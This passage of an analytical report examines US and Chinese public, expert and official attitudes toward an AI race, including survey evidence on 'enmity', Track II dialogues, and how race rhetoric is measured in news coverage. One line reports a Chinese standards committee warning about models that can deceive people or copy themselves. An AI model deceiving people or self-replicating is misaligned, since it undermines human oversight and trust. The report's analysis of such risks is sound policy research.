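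Beliefs about who is ahead matter too. Of Pew's respondents, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% weren't sure. People who believe their country has already lost the lead may feel they give up nothing by following the rules.

The question is closer to a standard gamble because it names China. But Change Research didn't state a risk of disaster, and a lead that might be lost is a much milder outcome than certain defeat. Some respondents may also have doubted that a Chinese system would be safe.

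Many respondents probably weren't thinking about catastrophe. Gallup combined safety with data security and didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Someone worried about her privacy isn't weighing a catastrophe against a Chinese victory, so the formula doesn't apply to her answer.

The public may also expect to gain less from winning than governments and companies do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who expect little benefit from an American victory have reason to prefer caution, whatever they think of China.

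A pollster could do much better by asking the public a standard gamble and randomly varying the stated risk across respondents. If 40% of one group accepted a 5% risk of disaster for an American victory and 15% of another accepted a 20% risk, roughly a quarter of the public would have an enmity between 0.05 and 0.2. The answers would still have the biases of standard gambles, but they would be on the right scale.

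### How Chinese people see the United States

The China Pulse survey, which the Carter Center and Emory University run twice a year, reached 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report in *Threat and Opportunity* that 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, up from 61% the previous summer. Warmth towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100. The summer figures come from a smaller pilot of 1,428 people, so I would not read much into the three-point fall in warmth, though the 12-point rise in perceived threat is harder to dismiss.

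Of those who saw a threat, 83% pointed to Taiwan and 80% to economics and trade, but only 31% to American political values. They seem to object mainly to what the United States does to Chinese interests. 68% of respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, compared with 75% for trade, 71% for global security and 29% for education. People can evidently feel threatened by a country without seeing its every technical advance as their loss. But innovation covers far more than AI, and the question didn't measure whether people would welcome an American lead.

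The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Favourability towards the United States rose from 1.85 to 2.38 out of 5 in a year, yet 79% believed that the American strategy was to contain China's development.

Unusually, this survey also measured rivalry and an AI disaster on the same scale. Respondents rated how much each of 17 challenges threatened China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Strategic competition with the United States ranked first at 3.60, and general or superintelligent AI out of control ranked thirteenth at 2.86.

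A threat rating combines how bad an event would be with how likely it seems, while enmity depends only on how bad the outcomes are. Nuclear war scored even lower, at 2.66, though people surely think it would be very bad. The ratings therefore don't establish that the Chinese public fears the rival more than the disaster, which would mean high enmity.

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports a telephone poll of 1,002 adults that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center conducted between April and June 2025. In the poll, 83% said the United States was not a friend to China. But 61% wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with limits on American power, using each when appropriate. Another 23% wanted mainly cooperation, and 15% wanted mainly limits.

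The two governments announced a trade deal while the interviews were under way. Before the announcement 13% of respondents called the United States a friend, and afterwards 20% did. The Tsinghua researchers produced a similar shift experimentally by giving some respondents news reports about trade between the two countries before asking everyone to rate the United States out of 100. People who read negative reports gave it 35.27 on average, those who read nothing 40.67, and those who read neutral reports 49.82. The 14.55-point gap between the negative and neutral groups is nearly five times the fall in warmth that China Pulse recorded. Enmity in the race model is a settled preference about outcomes, so a rating that moves this far after people read a few paragraphs about tariffs is a poor measure of it.

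In Chicago Council surveys, 41% of Chinese respondents wanted their country to play the dominant role in world leadership, compared with 22% of Americans when the Council last asked them, in 2023 (Smeltz and Dong, *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*). Sixty percent of Americans and 61% of Chinese preferred to cooperate with the other country while limiting its power.

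### How Americans see China

American hostility to China has been falling. Silver and Clancy (2026) report in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* that 27% of Americans had a favourable view of China in March 2026, up from 14% in 2023, while 71% had an unfavourable one. In January 2026, 28% called China an enemy, down from 42% in 2024, and 60% called it a competitor. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call China an enemy (44% against 14%), but the figure was 32% among Republicans under 50.

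The choice between "competitor" and "enemy" is an imperfect measure of enmity, because the question doesn't say what the two countries are competing for, and a competitor's victory could badly harm a respondent if the stakes are high enough. Answers also fluctuate: in the trend that Pew Research Center (2026) published, the share calling China an enemy was 35% in January 2022, 25% that spring and 38% a year later. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two surveys, which may have made China look milder by comparison.

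Americans' general feelings towards China are a poor guide to their feelings about Chinese AI. In May 2026 YouGov polled 1,068 American adult citizens, of whom 54% considered China unfriendly or an enemy. More respondents wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%). But 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and only 10% said they should. Support for sharing medical research was much higher, with 39% in favour and 31% against.

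American Compass found the same split. In its poll, 66% hoped President Trump would seek more economic cooperation at his summit with President Xi, yet 58% wanted to ban the sale of all AI chips to China. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% were most persuaded by the danger of AI, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17% by the need for the biggest possible lead in a race.

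That popular argument conflates the fear of Chinese domination with the fear that China would lose control of its system, and only the first counts towards enmity.

### Distrust and military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) connects trust with support for an AI build-up. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, and how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

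Jungherr and colleagues expected distrust of major powers to raise support for military AI. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. But in the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States were more supportive, perhaps because they were thinking about whose military would use the systems. The belief that AI is beneficial predicted support better than anything else, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Trust in a country is also vaguer than trust in the race models, which means expecting a rival to honour a deal rather than exploit it.

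People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. This weakens the hope that fear will make the public cautious. In the race model, a competitor that comes to fear disaster more has a lower enmity and takes more care. Some members of the public may reason instead that if a technology is dangerous, their own army must have it. However, the risk questions covered job losses and the manipulation of voters as well as existential threats, so the finding doesn't isolate fear of disaster.

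### Wording, caution and interested pollsters

Mentioning China changes American answers. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 66% wanted policies to limit rapid AI development. Support for restrictions weakened when the question raised the possibility of China leading in AI, though only a minority favored rapid development even then. Enmity above zero would produce this shift, but so could mentioning China to people who hadn't thought about the downsides of going slowly.

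Several pollsters have a stake in the result. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on chip sales to China, and its own poll found that the ban is popular. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, found that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development. These results may still be accurate. Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found that 77% of its respondents wanted companies either to slow down or to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. American Compass also reported that a quarter of voters don't think AI is a race, which doesn't help its campaign.

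In China, who sponsors a survey may matter less than the conditions under which people answer it. Kafura and colleagues warn of possible self-censorship and a closed media environment, although they note that other organisations have found similar patterns. A cautious respondent would presumably follow the official tone, sounding hostile during a trade war and friendlier after a deal. The rise from 13% to 20% in those calling the United States a friend could therefore reflect a change in opinion or in what seemed safe to tell a telephone interviewer. Online panels remove the interviewer, but respondents can still worry about who will read their answers. The Tsinghua centre also lists spreading China's policy positions abroad among its aims.

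### Whether the public constrains anyone

The enmity in the race model is that of whoever decides how careful to be, so the public's feelings matter only if officials and executives share them or have to respond to them.

American officials have so far found it easy to depart from public opinion on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Trump has nevertheless resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. RAND described the public and the administration as in agreement, based on its questions about leadership. Both want the United States to lead, but most voters would also accept slower progress for the sake of safety, so politicians can cite whichever answer supports their position.

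Voters also give little guidance on who should act. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News's respondents split almost evenly on whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion on military AI conditionally permissive, meaning that people tolerate most uses short of fully autonomous killing. Their study measured attitudes, not how policymakers respond to them.

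Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so the views of people closer to power, including students at elite universities, may be more informative than the public's. Popular nationalism could still make concessions politically risky. In the Tsinghua survey, 85% of respondents supported retaliation against American tariffs, and national dignity was the most common reason they gave. But the public also seems to follow its leaders. When Beijing agreed to the trade deal in May 2025, the share of Chinese who wanted a policy of friendly cooperation with the United States rose from 18% to 28%.

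## Surveys of AI researchers and national-security experts

Fairly few people make the decisions that affect how dangerous a race is. Company researchers and executives decide how long to test a system before releasing it, and officials decide whether to offer a rival an agreement. These people presumably also know more than most voters about how likely a rival's system is to work safely.

AI researchers and national-security experts are hard to survey because nobody keeps a complete list of the researchers, let alone of the officials who influence AI policy. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took names from AI papers on a preprint server and emailed 99,516 people. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4% of the number emailed. The questionnaire was in English only, and only 8% of those who named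 the country they worked in named China. More than three quarters worked in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to researchers to get worse as research moves into companies with reasons for secrecy.

Recruiting through an institution can work much better. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a course director at West Point, the American military academy, emailed 529 cadets and offered a little course credit. Of these, 236 (45%) took part in an experiment on advice from algorithms. They were less likely to misplace trust in the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education, so the public may be a poor stand-in for officers on other questions too. The public sample included urban adults in China, but the study included no Chinese cadets.

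### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

China's future elite is easier to survey than its current elite. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited students through "Treehole", online platforms open only to current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan through WeChat.

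Of the students, 60.7% disagreed with the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 25.7% agreed, and 13.6% were neutral or uncertain. A student could disagree without feeling goodwill, for example if she thought American companies were reckless or thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation. The statement also doesn't mention whether the United States would keep its side of a bargain, so the responses don't measure trust.

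Most of the students (64%) also weren't worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and only 17% were. They ranked misaligned AI last among the possible causes of human extinction. Among the risks of AI itself, they ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first, so the cooperation they had in mind may have concerned ordinary harms.

The students were also less supportive of a pause than Americans were. Among them, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults a similar question in 2023, 51% were in favour and 25% against. A worldwide pause would stop both countries, so fear of losing to the United States is an unlikely reason for opposing it. Optimism is a better explanation, as 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm.

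Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities can't represent the country, and that respondents may have given socially acceptable answers. The survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid. The statement about cooperation was one of two that Corvino and Li considered political, and the majority's answer matched the government's position.

The survey is now more than two and a half years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Later surveys in China have covered the general public. The Tsinghua poll of 2025 asked about out-of-control AI as a threat to the country, and Jungherr and colleagues asked about military AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom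 favoured international regulation.

That result is consistent with the students' answer, because two governments can cooperate while each writes its own rules. But it shows the risk of treating Beijing students' belief that cooperation was necessary as evidence that the Chinese public wants international control of AI.

### Whom AI researchers trust

The most direct evidence on whom AI researchers trust comes from an old survey, whose results were published in 2021. Its 524 respondents, who had all published at the top machine-learning conferences, rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

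A low rating for a Chinese company could reflect doubts about the safety of its system, fear of the government it would serve, or an expectation that it would break an agreement. Only fear of the government counts towards enmity, and readers can't tell from the rating how much of it comes from that fear.

Respondents had low trust in their own country's military as well as the rival's. An American researcher who thinks her country's armed forces would misuse a powerful AI has less to gain from an American victory, so if her opinion of the other side stays the same, her enmity is lower.

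More recent surveys have asked about trust in less detail. Between August and October 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom they found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults. According to eWeek, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fewer experts (53%) than members of the public (62%) doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively.

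The experts' employers made a bigger difference. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. People inside companies may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may think well of their own employer. Pew asked about American companies as a group, so we can't tell whether people at one AI developer trusted its competitors. Pew also didn't weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like.

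The largest gap between experts and the public was over the benefits of AI, with 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Optimism about AI can raise or lower enmity. A researcher who values her own side's win at 100, the rival's safe win at 60 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.4. If she learns that AI will also bring medical advances worth 100 to her whichever side wins, the values become 200, 160 and 0, and her enmity falls to 0.2. If only the winner gets the extra 100, her enmity rises to 0.7. Pew didn't ask whether the experts expected the benefits to be shared or to go only to the winner.

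O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers, only 0.2%, or fewer than ten, were about international competition or conflict. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The researchers surveyed were also much less enthusiastic about government funding of AI for the military than for healthcare or education.

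However, a researcher can name only one greatest worry, and one who named something else might still be badly upset by a Chinese victory. The 3.4% also doesn't mean that the other researchers thought a disaster impossible. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. That criticism is fair when the aim is to describe a profession, but an analyst who wants to adjust a measure of apparent enmity for doubts about safety needs a probability, which an open question can't supply.

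Both surveys date from the summer and autumn of 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could nearly match the best American systems at much lower cost. Researchers may well see Chinese competitors differently now.

### Foreign-policy and security experts

Foreign-policy scholars see China as a rival more uniformly than the American public does. Good Authority, a political science publication, reports an October 2024 poll in which 705 of the 5,026 international relations scholars contacted replied. Of those who replied, 93% described China as mostly a rival and 7% as mostly a partner. When a survey asked 1,000 American households the same question, 19% chose partner. The question was not about AI, and a scholar can call China a rival because of its navy or trade policy. All the scholars worked in the United States, as in every poll covered by *Snap Poll Methodology*,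 TRIP's guide to the series.

Two surveys from 2026 asked about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, emailed one to its members and to the heads and staff of partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal report on the 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

Respondents used a scale from 0 to 100 to predict how far the major countries would follow common, enforced rules on AI by 2035. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the average was 32. More respondents picked a US-China deal than any other event as the most likely trigger for a binding international agreement. They could pick it even if they thought a deal was very unlikely, so the result doesn't show that they expected one.

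The respondents' pessimism about common rules, an average of 32, could reflect doubts that China would comply, doubts that the United States would sign, or a belief that rules can't keep up with the technology, so it doesn't show whom they distrust. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, which is consistent with the race model, where fear of disaster lowers enmity.

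Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3% (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey doesn't measure Chinese expert opinion. Among those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older.

The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, surveyed people closer to power. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a sample that included former under secretaries, retired generals and people then serving in government. They answered 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind, said her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach.

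Over half of the 111 respondents put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with a possible catastrophe, at or above the most they would accept. This comparison seems to be the closest anyone has come to giving security officials a standard gamble.

It doesn't specify the alternative to taking the risk. Suppose an official puts the risk at 10% and finds that unacceptable. Her enmity is below 0.1 if she means that she would rather let a rival win safely, but it could have any value if she means that she would rather nobody built the system. In the second case, she might still want the United States to race, since if China would run the same 10% risk anyway, standing aside would save nobody and give up the benefits of winning. A majority who find the risk too high could therefore still support the policies that create it.

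Neither survey seems to have a counterpart among Chinese officials or security scholars. The published results also do not include American experts' views of China's reliability, such as how likely they think Beijing would be to keep an AI agreement that it could secretly break.

### What participants in unofficial dialogues report

The best source on Chinese experts' views is Track II dialogues, meetings in which scholars and former officials talk without representing their governments. The longest-running one on AI and security is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS, the Tsinghua centre that ran the 2025 public survey. CISS counts 14 rounds since October 2019.

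Participants in the dialogue describe fears that the two sides share. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. The dialogue has also produced a joint glossary of AI terms. Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, is more guarded in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao thinks the two countries may find it difficult to become partners in AI but share a responsibility not to contribute jointly to systemic or existential risk.

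These accounts come from people who were willing to attend, and such people may be very unrepresentative of their profession. Suppose one in ten security experts has low enmity, and those experts are ten times as likely as their colleagues to join a dialogue. Slightly more than half of the participants would then have low enmity, and even an honest observer in the room would greatly overestimate how common it is in the profession.

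Selection of this kind is likely. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, and Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that the Americans who attend such dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. The Chinese institutes are closer to the state. That may give their researchers more influence at home, but their American counterparts can't easily tell a personal opinion from an official message.

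The selection problem affects some testimony less than the rest. Participants have an incentive to stress common ground, so their doubts deserve more weight than their hopes. Xiao's remark that partnership may be difficult is therefore more informative than another call for dialogue. If the same participants changed their views over several years, that would also be useful evidence, although it might show only that people who keep meeting come to like each other.

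### The questions nobody has asked

A survey like the Institute for Security and Technology's could easily include a standard gamble. Respondents would suppose that a Chinese system would otherwise come first and would certainly work safely, then state the highest risk of losing control they would accept for the United States to win instead. They would also estimate how likely a Chinese system is to work safely in reality. To measure trust, they would need to estimate separately how likely the Chinese government is to prefer a pause that both sides keep over one that it secretly breaks.

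The answers would still be rough. Even if the 111 respondents had been a random sample, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But analysts have no answers now, and with rough ones they could distinguish an enmity of 0.05 from one of 0.5.

Nobody seems to have asked the staff of AI companies these questions either. A survey could ask employees of each leading developer to compare a safe win by each competitor, American or Chinese, with a risky win by their own firm. Their answers would give a separate measure of enmity for each pair of companies.

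The main obstacle in China would be getting candid answers. A technique called randomised response can give respondents some protection. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% answer yes, about 30% of the group hold the view, and no one can tell which of them do. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 40 respondents, roughly the number of experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua delegations, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points, so a useful survey would have to reach well beyond the existing delegates.

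## The arms race framing in American and Chinese discourse

Officials rarely answer surveys, but they often talk about AI in public, and many describe it as a race. The *arms race framing* presents AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. If researchers could count how often speakers use this framing, they could measure rivalry over time without surveys.

### How rhetoric becomes a number

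Most counts of the arms race framing so far come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its analysts first searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs (*Mainframes*, 2020). The same team then searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, *Contending Frames*, 2021).

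The analysts applied the label "competition frame" to any passage that presents AI as a contest in which at least two parties, whether states or firms, try to outdo each other. This is broader than the arms race framing because it also includes cases like Google and Amazon competing for engineers.

The simplest way to find a frame is to search for a list of words. Imbrie and colleagues took the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and searched for terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of the mention. They recorded 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame. Anyone can check a word list, but this method can't distinguish text that uses the frame from text that rejects it, so a headline reading "AI is not an arms race" would still match.

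In the earlier study, CSET sorted the occurrences by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for a change of policy or criticised it. A rising count can therefore partly reflect more criticism of the frame. For instance, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) calls the phrase "AI race" a misnomer.

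To see what their list had missed, Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles, apparently from those without a match, and found that six used one of the four frames. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 122,000 unmatched articles would use a frame. The list had matched 3,207 articles for all four frames together, so on this estimate it picked up only around half of the articles that used one. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

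A second method is to train software on examples that people have labelled, as Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) did in *RheFrameDetect* under a contract with CSET. Annotators labelled about 19,000 articles using a guide with examples and counter-examples. A sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in speech-recognition competitions counted as an example of the frame. A "trade war" didn't count unless it concerned AI, and a company "under fire" didn't count because the phrase describes only one side. The system searches for mentions of AI, identifies the articles and then the paragraphs that contain the frame, and marks the exact words.

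Two people independently labelled a tenth of the articles, and they agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs. Chance alone would produce high agreement because the frame is rare. Only about 7% of the AI articles contained it, and two coders who each picked 7% of articles at random would agree on 87% of them. The coders did much better than that on articles. The frame was about equally rare in paragraphs, so 87% agreement there is no better than chance if it is a simple percentage. But the software later learned to predict the paragraph labels quite well, which it couldn't have done if they were random, so Ghosh and Loustaunau may have calculated the figure in some other way.

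The software's accuracy also depended on whether it was classifying paragraphs or whole articles. Ghosh and Loustaunau report an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the software finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For paragraphs, the best version found 87% of the true cases and 76% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.81. For whole articles, the best F1 was only 0.33. One of the two versions with that score found a quarter of the articles with the frame, and half of its flags were wrong. Since the system examines paragraphs only in articles it has already flagged, with this version it would find roughly 0.25 × 0.87, or 22%, of the paragraphs an analyst wants.

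Errors of this size also make changes over time look smaller than they are. If 6.7% of articles contain the frame, as the human coders found, software with the article-level error rates above would flag about 3.4%. If the true share doubled to 13.4%, the software would flag only 4.9%, because the false alarms wouldn't double.

Language models offer a third method, since they can work from a written definition instead of thousands of labelled examples. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) tested models on news about climate change, then applied the same scheme to Covid-19 coverage and got results that agreed with earlier theory. An analyst could give a model CSET's definition and counter-examples, but would still have to check its labels against human coders' labels in each language. There is also no standard definition to start from. Stone (2026)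 complains in *Narrative Frames* that researchers who study metaphors in political discourse use inconsistent definitions and methods.

The last step is to divide by the volume of AI coverage, which removes the apparent growth in competition frames. In Imbrie and colleagues' data, the share of AI articles using the frame peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled off. The year 2020 accounts for 43% of the competition frames in nine years, but writers were producing far more articles about AI by then, and only 1.3% of that year's AI articles used the frame.

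Even the share of AI articles that use the competition frame can mislead, because it depends on the mix of sources. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 28% of the AI articles, and the frame appeared in roughly 1% of its AI items, compared with roughly 3% of those in *The New York Times*. A large enough increase in product announcements would therefore lower the overall share even if every newspaper used the frame more often. The share also depends on how the frame is detected. Human coders found it in 6.5% of AI articles from the same news database, nearly five times the 1.4% found with the word list, though the two samples weren't identical.

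Much of what these methods count has nothing to do with China. In articles with the competition frame, AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned and foreign governments 1.4%. One of Ghosh and Loustaunau's sample paragraphs is about robots struggling to get out of cars at a robotics competition. The data for both studies end by 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small, so the more recent history of the framing has to come from quotations.

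### The race in American politics

In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that the rhetoric of a race for strategic advantage in AI could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to promote more cooperative ways of describing the technology.

American politics went the other way. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history by Transformer, dates the fear of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg was using the argument in a domestic policy debate. Testifying to senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's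 former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

Some in Washington then made the goal of the race artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

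By 2025 race language was routine in both American parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. In May, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued that America should beat China by innovating faster, without European-style rules. His Democratic colleague Maria Cantwell also wanted to beat China. That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race without it. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.

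Companies used the same language when the government asked for advice on the plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and referred to it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic supported maintaining American dominance.

American talk of winning the AI race stayed much the same when policy on chip exports to China changed. For the Biden administration, winning meant keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, then the Trump White House's lead official on AI, argued that America wins if the world runs on its technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the Action Plan's slogan with the decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Trump was still proclaiming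 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, after the chip controls had been loosened further.

### What Chinese officials and media call it

Chinese writers can choose between several words where an English translator may write "race" or "competition".

| Word | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| *jingzheng* (竞争) | Competition of any kind, including between firms in a market |
| *jingsai* (竞赛) | An organised contest, such as a mathematics competition; also the second half of the phrase for "arms race" |
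| *boyi* (博弈) | A game of strategy, and the word in "game theory"; commentators use it for manoeuvring between great powers |

The State Council's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition (*jingzheng*). Its target for 2030 is harder to translate, because Chinese has no articles and *zhuyao* (主要) can mean either "main" or "major". China could have been aiming to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, which would rule out an equally successful rival, or a major one, which would not.

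Xi Jinping's language is ambitious and sometimes military. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged it to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Abiri reads this as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The quotations he gives don't fully support that reading, since Xi neither names a rival in them nor describes what would happen if China came second. The computer scientist Gao Wen is closer to the American style. He described AI in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* as a strategic commanding height in competition between major powers.

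When Chinese officials do refer to the United States, they tend to complain about obstruction. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously holding others back. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, an article in the state-run Global Times, compares American restrictions with the Cold War embargo on the socialist bloc. Officials have also warned against the race itself. According to 4o4-ai's *Promising signals on AI governance from China*, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described unchecked AI competition between countries at Davos in 2025 as a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

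In June 2026, shortly after the two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI, the People's Daily article *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) called for "healthy competition" and an end to zero-sum thinking. It was published under Zhong Sheng, a pen name the newspaper often uses for its views on foreign policy. The article also accused some Americans of turning AI into a weapon and warned of an "AI iron curtain". A coder who had to label it either cooperative or competitive could defend either choice.

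In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, objects to the word "race" on three grounds. AI development depends on supply chains, talent and open-source work that cross borders. A race rewards speed over safety and makes it harder to share information. It also leads each side to see the other's gains as its own losses, so that even precautions look like strategic moves. Xiao doesn't deny that the countries are competing, but wants them to manage shared risks separately from their competition over capabilities, starting with small steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing.

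### Statements about extreme risks

Statements about disaster are as relevant to enmity as statements about rivals, because a government that fears disaster more has lower enmity, other things being equal. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements from the two countries. For China, they searched first for the usual term for AGI, then for related words such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They gave priority to statements by officials and by experts likely to advise those officials.

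Researchers and officials in China and the United States have expressed similar fears about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In the United States, Representative Don Beyer argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. The clearest difference was that the Chinese committee also treated content that violates "core socialist values" as a security risk.

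Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could show that such statements exist in both the United States and China but not how common they are. They left competition between the two countries for future work, so readers can't tell from their collection whether the speakers who fear disaster also want their country to win.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety partly to join a global class of visionaries, but considers it unlikely that they do so mainly to mislead foreigners. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing evidence of concern about AI risks in Chinese research papers and government documents as well as in public statements. This is more persuasive evidence of sincerity than public statements alone, since research takes more effort than a speech.

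### Does race talk describe a race or create one?

Those who think the race is real can point to both sides' actions. The United States restricts chip exports, and Chinese leaders are trying to make their country self-sufficient in chips. In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand reported, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who had said that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", never money. Some Chinese scholars also talk about winning. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, wants the government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad with a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss.

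Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, points to China's treatment of the Uighurs and argues that Beijing wants to use AI for political control and to remake the world in its image. If he is right, a Chinese victory could be very bad for Americans even if the technology worked perfectly. In that case, calling AI a race is a fair warning.

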